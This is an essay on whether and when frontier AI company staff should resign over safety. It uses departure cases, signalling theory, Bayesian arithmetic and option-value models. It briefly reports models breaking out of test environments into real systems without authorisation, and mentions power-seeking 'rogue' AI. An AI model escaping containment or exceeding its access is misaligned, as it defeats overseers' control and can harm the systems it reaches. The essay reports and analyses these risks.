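# When to Resign from an AI Company over Safety, and Whether to Set Personal Red Lines in Advance

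## The choice facing a worried insider

Since 2023, a number of researchers and engineers have publicly resigned from the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, meaning that they quit and openly gave the company's conduct as the reason. Others at these companies share their worry but have so far stayed. They have to judge whether and when leaving would do any good, and some try to decide in advance what would make them leave.

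Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, according to the Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

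Most technical staff at these companies work on making the models more capable. Some safety staff research alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. OpenAI once had a team, Superalignment, that was meant to solve this problem before a dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived. According to an article in Lawfare, the company publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources, then dissolved it almost as soon as its two leaders left in May 2024. Other safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team was initially responsible for cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others build defences against misuse or write the safety reports released with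 new models.

Some insiders think their employer's product could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the abilities that cause concern. A model might coach an untrained person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, greatly strengthen the hackers of a mid-ranking state, find new software flaws much faster than people can, or automate AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. He also discusses "rogue" AI, meaning a system that seeks power its makers never meant it to have, and says the science of detecting or preventing it is young. The fear became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and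 got into real computer systems without authorisation, as Huamani reports.

The worry extends beyond junior or disaffected staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

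People who believe this still have reasons to work there, and most of those reasons appear in a forum debate set off by Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that one more employee cannot influence a company of a thousand and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". One commenter listed the benefits of working there as well-funded safety research, helping to steer the company at critical moments, influence on colleagues, and having more safety-minded people in a position to alert governments. The two sides disagree about how much insiders achieve from day to day, but the part of the case for staying that involves steering the company and alerting governments depends on insiders being willing to act when needed.

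### Departures from 2023 to autumn 2026

The list below covers people who left over safety or ethics and said something in public about it.

- 1 May 2023, Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* that he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- April 2024, OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.
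- 14 May 2024, OpenAI. Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment, resigned, and three days later wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- 9 February 2026, Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, head of the Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for going, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).
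- 11 February 2026, OpenAI. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in a *New York Times* essay over the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users, as Entrepreneur also reports.
- 9 June 2026, Google DeepMind. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left because Google had signed a contract giving the Pentagon use of its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, by the account of Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.
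- 8 September 2026, Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation and said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, as Huamani reports.
- 3 October 2026, OpenAI. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, explained in an *Atlantic* essay that the company was sprinting between launches without enough care, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The date is that of the essay.
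- 21 October 2026, Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had stepped down over the company's current military contracts, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported on that day.

The list is incomplete. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several Google employees besides Turner and Liguori said they had resigned over the April 2026 Pentagon deal. The list also omits everyone who left without comment and everyone who considered leaving but stayed, so it cannot show how often worried people leave.

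Hitzig, Turner and Liguori each objected to a particular business decision, and an outsider can find out whether a company sells advertising or has signed a military contract. Kokotajlo, Leike, Coxon and Robinson objected to where their companies were heading. This difference in their stated reasons matters for timing. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, complained about its culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An outsider has little evidence for choosing between those accounts.

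Not all of these people worked in safety. Coxon researched pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of data, so he had spent his time making the models more capable.

### Four things a worried employee can do

Public argument about these cases tends to run together four acts that have different costs and reach different people.

An employee can object inside the company. Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" before the disagreement reached a breaking point, and Turner sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms before he gave up. An employee who objects internally keeps the job, the access and whatever influence comes with them, but if the objection fails, the public usually doesn't hear of it.

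An employee can speak publicly and stay. Fortune (2026) reported that when Coxon's warning spread, Hubinger reposted it and called it correct while remaining at Anthropic. According to Turner, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, added his name to a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon and stayed at Google after his own company signed. Such speech can carry authority, but listeners must reconcile the warning with the speaker's decision to stay.

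Leaving quietly deprives the company of a worker and an internal critic, but tells outsiders very little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Leike's co-lead, resigned in the same week as Leike, but said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. By August 2024, Kokotajlo could name eight more people who had left the company's AGI safety research, according to Fortune (2024). That many departures suggests a problem, but outsiders can't tell from the number alone what the problem is.

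Insiders have sometimes risked losing money by speaking out after they leave. Under OpenAI's exit terms in early 2024, a former employee who criticised the company probably stood to lose millions of dollars in vested stock, as the Center for AI Policy explained at the time, drawing on reporting by the journalist Kelsey Piper. OpenAI abandoned those terms in May 2024.

The remaining act is public resignation, which means leaving and saying openly that the employer's conduct is the reason. Leike at first said only that he had resigned, then three days later gave his employer's conduct as the reason. Some famous departures do not quite fit this definition. Hinton made a point of saying that Google had acted responsibly and that he wanted the freedom to talk about AI in general. Sharma published his letter but did not name anything Anthropic had done. He wrote of "how hard it is to truly let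 our values govern our actions", which a reader may or may not take as a criticism of the company.

### Frameworks, tripwires and lines

AI companies have also made conditional promises, and much of the vocabulary for personal promises comes from theirs. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version that the company has since replaced, describes the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea with the evaluation group METR, says such a promise could work without being ironclad, because falling short would embarrass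 the company and so it would try hard to have the safeguards ready in time.

Karnofsky reports that by December 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. In a commitment of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", he called X the "tripwire". He traced the first major discussion of such thresholds to late 2023. He also thought they could be too vague. One of Google's thresholds was whether a model was "significantly enabling" an amateur to develop known biological threats, which leaves a lot of room for argument about whether a given model has reached it. He proposed pairing each tripwire with the hardest test that anyone could realistically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

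Applied to a person instead of a company, the terms mean the following.

A **personal red line** is a condition under which someone has decided in advance to leave. A **yellow line**, also set in advance, commits them only to reconsidering whether to stay. A commenter called Jason drew this distinction under Elmore's post, suggesting that people who join a frontier company anyway might publicly commit to both kinds of line to guard against the company's influence on their judgement. A **tripwire**, in the personal sense, is an observable event that shows a line has been crossed.

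A safety researcher might set a red line by deciding to leave if the company releases a model without the protections its own framework requires. The tripwire might be a launch that goes ahead without those protections after the company's own tests put the model over a threshold. The same researcher might set a yellow line at the safety team losing the computing power management had promised it. Leike complained of something close to this when he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute".

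A **clear breach** is an act by the employer that outsiders can recognise as breaking a promise or a basic safety standard. A red line need not be a clear breach. For example, someone may reasonably decide to leave if they lose trust in the chief executive, even though nobody else can observe that loss of trust. A worried employee also can't rely on the company's framework for a full list of reasons to leave. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to other documents. Such a policy isn't meant to cover advertising in a chatbot, which led Hitzig to leave OpenAI.

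People can disagree about whether even a written promise has been broken. Google DeepMind's leaders pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new company principles that no longer ruled out weapons work. He then said in an interview that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner thinks the two statements cannot both be true.

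One question for an employee who is worried but undecided is when to leave. Resigning now over a general unease gives the warning early but may leave outsiders with nothing they can check. Waiting for a clear breach would give them something definite and allow time to object from inside, but the breach may come too late or never.

The other question is whether to decide in advance what would justify leaving. The blogger lovkush, who thinks staff at frontier companies should make their red lines public, suggested this to an Anthropic researcher at a party. The researcher expected people to copy a standard statement with no consequences attached.

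The value of waiting to resign until a red line is crossed depends on how likely the person is to leave when that happens. Turner watched senior colleagues sign a pledge and then stay, and concluded that people do not reliably stand firm. Suppose a clear breach is certain to come, and resigning then would do three times as much good as resigning today. Someone with a one in four chance of leaving at that point should expect waiting to do three-quarters as much good as resigning now, before counting whatever good or harm their work does in the meantime.

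## How a public resignation persuades, and whether it can be done only once

*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies have at times advertised the dangers of their own technology, and that sceptics think they do it to make their products seem all-powerful. A warning is harder to dismiss this way when the person making it has just given up a well-paid job. Anyone can warn about AI for free, but economists would call the resignation a costly signal, meaning an act that persuades because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it.

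The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In a simplified version of its example, a poor worker produces 1 unit of value, a good worker produces 2, and employers pay what they expect to get. Every applicant would claim to be good, so employers learn nothing from the claim. Suppose that a year of education takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay for a poor worker but only half a unit for a good one, and that employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Good workers will get the education, because they gain 1 unit of pay for 0.75 units of effort, while poor workers won't, because the same gain would take them 1.5. Employers then find that their educated workers are better, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

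The sorting works because education is a greater burden for one group than for the other. If the burden were the same for everyone, either both groups would study or neither would, and employers would learn nothing, however great the burden was. A resignation therefore persuades to the extent that leaving is easier for someone who means it than for someone who doesn't. It probably is easier, because an employee who thinks the company is endangering the world finds it painful to stay, and one who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few years has less reason to value shares that pay out later. An employee with neither belief gives up the same money and gets little except attention in return.

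How much people give up by resigning varies a lot. Someone with a rival's offer gives up little, while a researcher on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep). He answered sceptics by pointing out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. But he kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a sceptic could still say that he profits from hype about AI in general. Mills notes that earlier safety leavers, particularly at Google, had worked for years and presumably left after their stock had vested. They gave up future pay, but an outsider can't easily tell how much.

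Even when someone gives up a great deal to resign, the resignation shows only that they are sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. The audience learns something about the company only if the person was also in a position to know. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. The equity he gave up is therefore good evidence that he feared what was coming, but hardly any evidence that Anthropic had already broken a safety rule.

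Spence's employers also have an advantage over the audience for a resignation, because they hire repeatedly and find out whether the educated workers were any good. The public has seen a few dozen safety resignations at most and has rarely found out whether the company was unsafe, so people have to guess how much such a resignation means.

### How far it should move an audience

The guess can at least be made explicit. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

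Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is seriously unsafe. Of 100 companies that look the same from outside, it would then expect 20 to be unsafe and 80 to be safe. If a certain kind of resignation happens at 40 percent of the unsafe companies and 20 percent of the safe ones, it is twice as likely at an unsafe company. It happens at eight unsafe companies and 16 safe ones, so anyone who hears of one should put the chance that the company is unsafe at 8 in 24, or 33 percent. If it happens at only 5 percent of safe companies, it is eight times as likely at an unsafe one. Eight unsafe companies and four safe ones then have such a resignation, so the chance should rise to 8 in 12, or 67 percent.

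Statisticians call the "twice" and the "eight times" likelihood ratios. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by eight gives 8 to 4, which is 67 percent again.

| Belief before the resignation | After a twofold signal | After an eightfold signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
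| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The bottom row could describe a company after a public scandal. If the scandal has already raised belief to 90 percent, the eightfold signal raises it to 98.6 percent, a gain of less than nine points, compared with 47 points from a start of 20 percent. Even that probably overstates the effect of a late resignation, because an employee who quits over something everyone has read about is reacting to the same evidence as everyone else and adds little beyond an informed opinion of it. A resignation is most informative when the insider knows something the public does not.

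Small gains in belief can still change decisions. A regulator who will act only when at least 95 percent sure would do nothing at 90 percent but would act at 98.6. The signal does little for an audience that starts out almost certain that the company is fine, as the top row shows. An eightfold signal raises belief most when belief starts at about 26 percent, so a resignation does most to persuade people who are already somewhat suspicious.

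The effect of a public resignation depends on what its audience already believes and knows. Senator Bernie Sanders had been calling for AI regulation before he publicly agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon probably didn't change Sanders's mind, but he gave him something to cite, and Sanders was soon telling the public that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Colleagues already know much of what the person resigning knows. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that a "flood of messages" followed inside Anthropic. For many employees there, the news may have been that a colleague was willing to leave.

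A public resignation also sends a message to the company's management. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports Coxon's claim that the leading companies only "give lip service to slowing down" so that their worried employees don't leave en masse. If he is right, managers will see one resignation mainly as a sign of how many more will follow.

### Letters that name no conduct

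The likelihood ratio depends heavily on what the person says when leaving. Compare two resignations from the same week of February 2026. In a two-page, footnoted letter to his Anthropic colleagues, Mrinank Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", as recounted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. A thoughtful person might write such a letter on leaving a reckless company, or nearly the same letter on leaving a careful one because of exhaustion or a change of vocation. If the letter is one and a half times as likely in the first case, an audience that saw a 20 percent chance that the company was reckless should raise its estimate only to 27 percent.

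Hitzig's essay was much more specific. She named the conduct, ChatGPT's advertising, and made a prediction about it that readers can check in a year or two. OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the company to stop keeping those promises, because it was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules.

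A resignation letter can be specific without being informative in the sense of the last section's arithmetic. OpenAI had already announced the advertising, so Hitzig revealed no hidden fact about it, but she added an insider's judgement of where the incentives would lead. A letter should persuade outsiders most when it describes conduct that they did not know about and can confirm once they know where to look, such as a safety test that the company promised and then skipped. Few people can write such a letter, because many insiders never see conduct like this, and those who do may have signed confidentiality agreements that keep them from describing it.

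By his own account, Coxon's announcement was weak evidence that Anthropic was breaking its own rules. But he also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and an insider has real knowledge of what his colleagues believe. Colleagues could also confirm this claim, as Hubinger did in his reply, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same resignation can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so a reader has to ask what the leaver was in a position to see.

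### What a resignation uses up

Many people who think about quitting believe they can resign publicly only once, and so should save it. In forum discussions about whether staff at AI companies should organise, the argument is that employees have bargaining power because the company wants to keep them, and they lose that power once they carry out a threat to resign. Commentators on British politics have noticed something similar about ministers. An article in Prospect calls resigning a minister's "one moment of significance", and observes that few things ministers write are read as widely as their resignation letters.

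A person who resigns loses access to unreleased models, test results and internal arguments, along with any chance to object before a decision. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because an AI company may release several major models in a year. Someone who left in September cannot say from experience how the company tested a model in December. They also can't make news again the next month by quitting the same company.

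The argument about bargaining power is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, it applies only to the person who leaves. Management may take the remaining employees' threats more seriously after seeing a colleague go. Second, staying can also weaken a person's bargaining power. An employee who says they will quit if the company breaks a certain promise, and who stays when it does, will find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

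A former insider can still speak publicly after resigning, with the standing of someone who gave something up. Two months after he resigned, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University, in conversation with Rob Reich, a political scientist who advises California's governor on AI. Coxon argued that governments should limit AI training to 5 percent of the world's AI computing, and that an international agency should monitor chips to enforce the limit. He still had an audience, but he evidently doubted that this was enough, and Grayson quotes him as saying, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind".

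An employee who leaves quietly can still turn the departure into a public resignation later. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 and told the public only in late January 2025, when he wrote that the pace of AI development frightened him. Kokotajlo was still giving reporters new information about OpenAI four months after he left. Waiting gives the person time to take legal advice, find another income and choose a moment when legislators are paying attention. But the person's inside knowledge becomes dated in the meantime, and listeners may reasonably wonder why someone so alarmed waited.

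A person can also resign a second time, from a different employer. Researchers often move between these companies. Coxon had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of his public break with OpenAI, so he could one day resign from a frontier company again. Companies may be reluctant to hire a known critic, however, and the second signal would probably be weaker. If someone has quit in protest before, the audience will suspect that they would quit almost anywhere, which raises the chance of seeing the resignation at a safe company and brings the likelihood ratio closer to one. A second resignation would be more persuasive from someone who had praised the new employer's safety work for years before turning against it.

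So a resignation can make headlines only once, and after resigning, a person can no longer threaten to leave. But a former employee can give testimony many times, to different people.

### Whether several resignations add up

If resignations were independent pieces of evidence, three that were each twice as likely at an unsafe company as at a safe one would together be eight times as likely. That would raise an audience's estimate of the chance that the company is unsafe from 20 percent to 67 percent. Three vague resignation letters, each only 1.2 times as likely at an unsafe company, would raise it to just 30 percent.

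Resignations are seldom independent. People who leave the same team often know each other and have seen the same documents, and one may leave because another did. The tenth person to resign over a test result tells outsiders little more about the result than the first did, though ten resignations do show that the first person was not simply eccentric. A company with thousands of employees will also lose a few unhappy ones each year however well it behaves, so a count of departures means little without some idea of how many people had the same information and stayed.

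Press coverage tends to skip this step. The February 2026 article that described Sharma's and Hitzig's exits counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" from three companies in a week, and treated ethical concern as their shared motive. Two of the four were Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI. Their farewells sounded friendly, and Musk claimed to have pushed them out. The article also included a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired in January over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, so her case may fit the pattern, but an outsider can't tell. Readers who count all of these as safety resignations will overestimate the evidence, and those who notice the mixture may start to discount the real ones.

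That article ended with some impatience, doubting that anything would come from employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". This is one journalist's reaction, but it is what we would expect if repetition tires people. Coxon's post, however, came after more than two years of similar departures and still reached an enormous audience. Both cases are consistent with audiences tiring of vagueness sooner than of resignations, but Coxon's post also followed a summer of alarming incidents, which may better explain the interest.

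In forum debates, some people expect that if all the alignment researchers at the leading companies resigned at once and said why, they would shock policymakers into paying attention. Sceptics reply that the companies could carry on and still claim to have alignment staff, because many other employees work on getting models to do what users want, and a legislator would struggle to tell the difference. Nobody has tried it, and which side is right depends on how well policymakers understand who does what inside these companies.

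### Formal models of quitting in protest

Political scientists have modelled a closely related choice, which civil servants face when they hate a new government's policy. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) examines who quits and what happens afterwards. The study was prompted by the departure of many senior officials from the US State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017.

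Their model has a president and an official, and two periods with an election between them. In each period, both try to develop a new policy, and more effort makes success more likely. The president then chooses one of the available proposals or keeps the current policy. The official must either help carry out the choice or quit. If the official quits, a replacement who doesn't care about policy takes over and the policy goes ahead anyway. The official gains only "clean hands", the relief of having no part in it.

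An official in this model quits when

*loss from helping to carry out the policy > expected value of being in the job next period.*

The rule leads to the surprising prediction that moderates tend to quit, while many extremists wait the president out. Put policies on a line with the present one at 0, and suppose that one official's ideal policy is 0.2 and another's is 1. A hostile president then moves policy to −0.5. This is half a unit further from what each official wants, so both lose the same amount by staying. If the next president is from the other party and moves policy to 0.75, the official who wants 1 will be delighted. The one who wants 0.2 will think that the new policy overshoots and is worse than the original one at 0, and so has less reason to wait for it.

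A smaller group stays for a reason Cameron and de Figueiredo call "I can make a difference", which people at AI companies will recognise. These officials are moderates under a broadly friendly president who goes somewhat too far. Suppose the president moves policy to 0.75 and the official's ideal is 0.35. The official loses only 0.05 by staying and has some chance of shaping policy next time, but only if the president fails to produce a plan of his own. In the model, an official with much more moderate views than this leaves.

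Over several changes of government, the moderates leave, and only extremists and people who make little effort remain. The departures barely harm the president who caused them, since the policy he wanted is already in force. They mostly harm a successor from the other party.

Only parts of the model carry over well to AI companies. In the model, quitting for conscience alone changes nothing, but only because the model assumes that the policy always survives the departure. It also rules out sabotage and includes an election, whereas a worried researcher has no fixed date on which the chief executive might be replaced. The model's most useful lesson for outsiders is that staying does not imply approval, since some of the people most opposed to a policy may have decided to wait.

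In the model, people who leave also have no further influence on policy. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper based on LinkedIn data about US federal employees, casts doubt on that. It finds that policy-minded officials leave disproportionately for non-profit organisations, where they continue to influence policy.

Cameron and de Figueiredo consider whether a government could pay such people enough to stay, and conclude that this would be very awkward politically, partly because a president from one party would be paying to keep officials for the other party's benefit. An AI company does not have this problem. Equity that vests over time rewards people for staying through decisions they dislike. It also makes resigning before it vests more costly, and therefore more persuasive.

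The model's largest omission for this topic is the audience. Nobody in the model watches the official quit or learns anything from it, so quitting is not a signal. A simple extension would add the influence the official expects to gain over outsiders to the left-hand side of the rule. More people would then quit, some of them over policies they only mildly dislike. An audience that understood this would believe each of them a little less, for the same reason that employers would stop trusting education as a signal if it became easy for everyone to get.

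## What waiting gains and what it risks

An employee who stays this month can still resign next month, but after resigning they can seldom get back the same job with the same access. Economists have studied choices like this, where one option is hard to undo, since the 1970s, mostly to decide when to clear a forest or build a factory. They found that it is often better to put off an irreversible step, even when taking it today looks worthwhile. Option value is what someone gains by putting off such a choice until they know more.

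In environmental economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued that uncertainty about how much an activity will harm the environment can itself be a reason to restrict it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the reasoning with a forest. The owner knows roughly what the land would earn as farmland, but not whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. The owner can't undo clearing the forest, but can wait and clear it later if it turns out that it holds none. To justify clearing it now, farming therefore has to be worth more than preservation by an extra margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) shows that this margin is the expected loss from clearing a forest that the owner would later want back.

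Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies, counting the lost chance to wait as part of the cost of investing. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives an example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings in an expected $1,100 in today's money for an outlay of $800, a gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain is $386, also in today's money. The firm loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of building just before the price falls, and the option to wait is worth the extra $86.

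Waiting is sometimes the worse choice. If the factory cost $600, building at once would be worth $500 and waiting only $477, because the firm would have little to regret even if the price fell. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when there is less time to delay or when delay costs more.

The example also assumes that the firm will build if the price goes up. If there were only a three in four chance that its managers would follow through, waiting would be worth $290, and they should build now. Economists can usually ignore this possibility because a firm that sees a profit will probably take it, but an employee may stay even after seeing a reason to resign.

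### A rule for two periods

The same method works for a resignation if we divide time into now and later. Someone who leaves now does an amount of good *L*. Someone who waits does an amount *w* at the company in the meantime, and then one of two things happens. With probability *p* there is a clear breach, and the employee leaves with probability *f*, which is their follow-through. Leaving at that point does an amount of good *B*, and staying on after the breach counts as zero. If there is no breach, staying on does an amount *v*. Waiting is the better choice when

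*w + p·f·B + (1 − p)·v > L.*

Suppose, using invented figures and arbitrary units, that an employee would do 10 units of good by leaving now, or 2 through their work while they wait. They see a 30 percent chance of a clear breach. Resigning after a breach would do 30 units of good, because outsiders could check the complaint, and staying on if there were no breach would do 3.

If the employee is certain to leave after a breach, waiting is worth 2 + 9 + 2.1 = 13.1, which is more than the 10 from leaving now. If there is only a 50% chance that they will leave after a breach, the middle term halves and waiting is worth 8.6, so they should go now. The two options are worth the same when that chance is about 66%. The company and the employee's view of its dangers are the same in both cases, so doubt about their own future conduct is enough to reverse the decision.

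That doubt can also reduce the option value to zero. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that Dixit and Pindyck measure option value as the best result for someone who can act now or later, minus the best result for someone who must act now or never. The employee who is certain to leave has an option worth 13.1 − 10 = 3.1. The employee with an even chance of leaving does best to leave today whether or not they can wait, so their option is worth nothing.

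Arrow and Fisher instead measure the value of learning to someone who has already decided to postpone. Traeger shows that this value can be positive even when postponing is a mistake. The employee with an even chance of leaving gets 4.5 of their 8.6 units from being able to react to a breach, but would still do more good by leaving now. An employee who expects to know more in six months may well be right, but that alone doesn't justify waiting.

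### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input at a time. The last column shows how likely the employee must be to leave after a breach for waiting to be worth as much as leaving now.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting with certain follow-through | Follow-through needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 66% |
| Chance of a clear breach is 50%, not 30% | 18.5 | 43% |
| 20% chance of dismissal first | 10.9 | 88% |
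| 20% chance that the employee never learns of the breach | 11.3 | 82% |
| Breach comes late, so leaving is worth 20, not 30 | 10.1 | 98% |
| Work in the meantime does harm (−1, not 2) | 10.1 | 99% |

The dismissal row assumes that a dismissed employee does no further good, which is a little too pessimistic. They can still speak out, though outsiders may suspect a grudge. The chance to object internally is one of the main reasons to stay, but objecting probably also makes dismissal more likely. A company can also sideline a critic without firing them, by moving them to a project where they will see less.

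Whether the employee would learn of a breach matters as much as whether they would act on it. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning can't affect a decision if there is no way to find out that the decision was wrong. The rule multiplies the chance of noticing a breach by the chance of leaving over it. An employee with an 80 percent chance of each has a 64 percent chance of doing both, just short of the 66 percent needed. Waiting therefore suits someone who runs safety tests or writes release reports better than someone who would hear of a skipped test from the newspapers. If the breach is hidden from the public but not from the employee, a resignation that reveals it could be worth more than 30, because outsiders would learn something new.

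A late breach can do harm that can't be undone, which the factory example leaves out because a firm that waits too long loses only some sales. The OECD chapter discusses a closer parallel in climate policy, where a government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover but also allows warming it can't reverse. Similarly, a worried employee can't take back a resignation, but if the company fails to protect a dangerous model from thieves, resigning the next day won't get the model back. If leaving after a breach is worth less than about 19.7, the employee in the example should resign now, however sure they are of themselves.

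The last row concerns people whose work adds to the danger. If someone's job is to make models more capable and they think that is harmful, then *w* is negative. If *w* is below −1.1, waiting is not worthwhile, however reliably they would follow through. Waiting is probably worse for them than the table suggests, because they would do the same work if no breach came, so *v* would be negative too. If *v* and *w* are both −1, waiting is worth at most 7.3. This makes it easier to understand why Coxon, who worked on pre-training, did not wait for Anthropic to break a rule.

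Several small problems can reduce the value of waiting as much as one large one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of dismissal and a 10 percent chance of missing the breach, leaving is worth 10 percent less because the breach comes late, and *w* falls from 2 to 1.5. Each problem seems tolerable, but together they bring the value of waiting to just under 10, even for someone certain to leave.

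### Shorter timelines

How long the employee can wait depends on how soon they expect very powerful AI. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecast sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast was the earliest in the group, and it gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

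The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The forecasters now consider it urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and say that companies are not on track to align such a system.

If they are right, a warning has less time to work. A legislature may need a year or more to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Delay also uses up a larger share of the time left. If the superhuman researcher arrives in September 2027, an employee who waits from the start of December 2026 until March has used a third of the time before it arrives. But each decision about testing or releasing a model, and the judgement of the people who help make it, may matter more in these months than in earlier years.

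Higher stakes change the decision only if they change some values in the rule more than others, since doubling every value doubles both sides. Suppose the employee thinks that politics is now too slow for any warning to do much good, so that leaving is worth 5 today and 15 after a breach. Waiting is then worth 8.6 to someone certain to leave after a breach, and it is justified even if they are only 20 percent likely to follow through, because their everyday work now counts for more by comparison. But if a warning today would still be worth 10 and only the later one has fallen to 15, waiting is still worth 8.6, so the employee should leave now. If the good they can do inside has also doubled to 4, waiting is better again, but only if they are at least 87 percent likely to follow through.

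Shorter timelines could also weaken an employee's bargaining power. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would, by definition, prefer it to its human staff. The company would have little reason to fear a walkout and might have already laid off many of the people who would have noticed a breach. Anyone who plans to threaten to leave probably has to do so before then, but the breach they are waiting for may come later.

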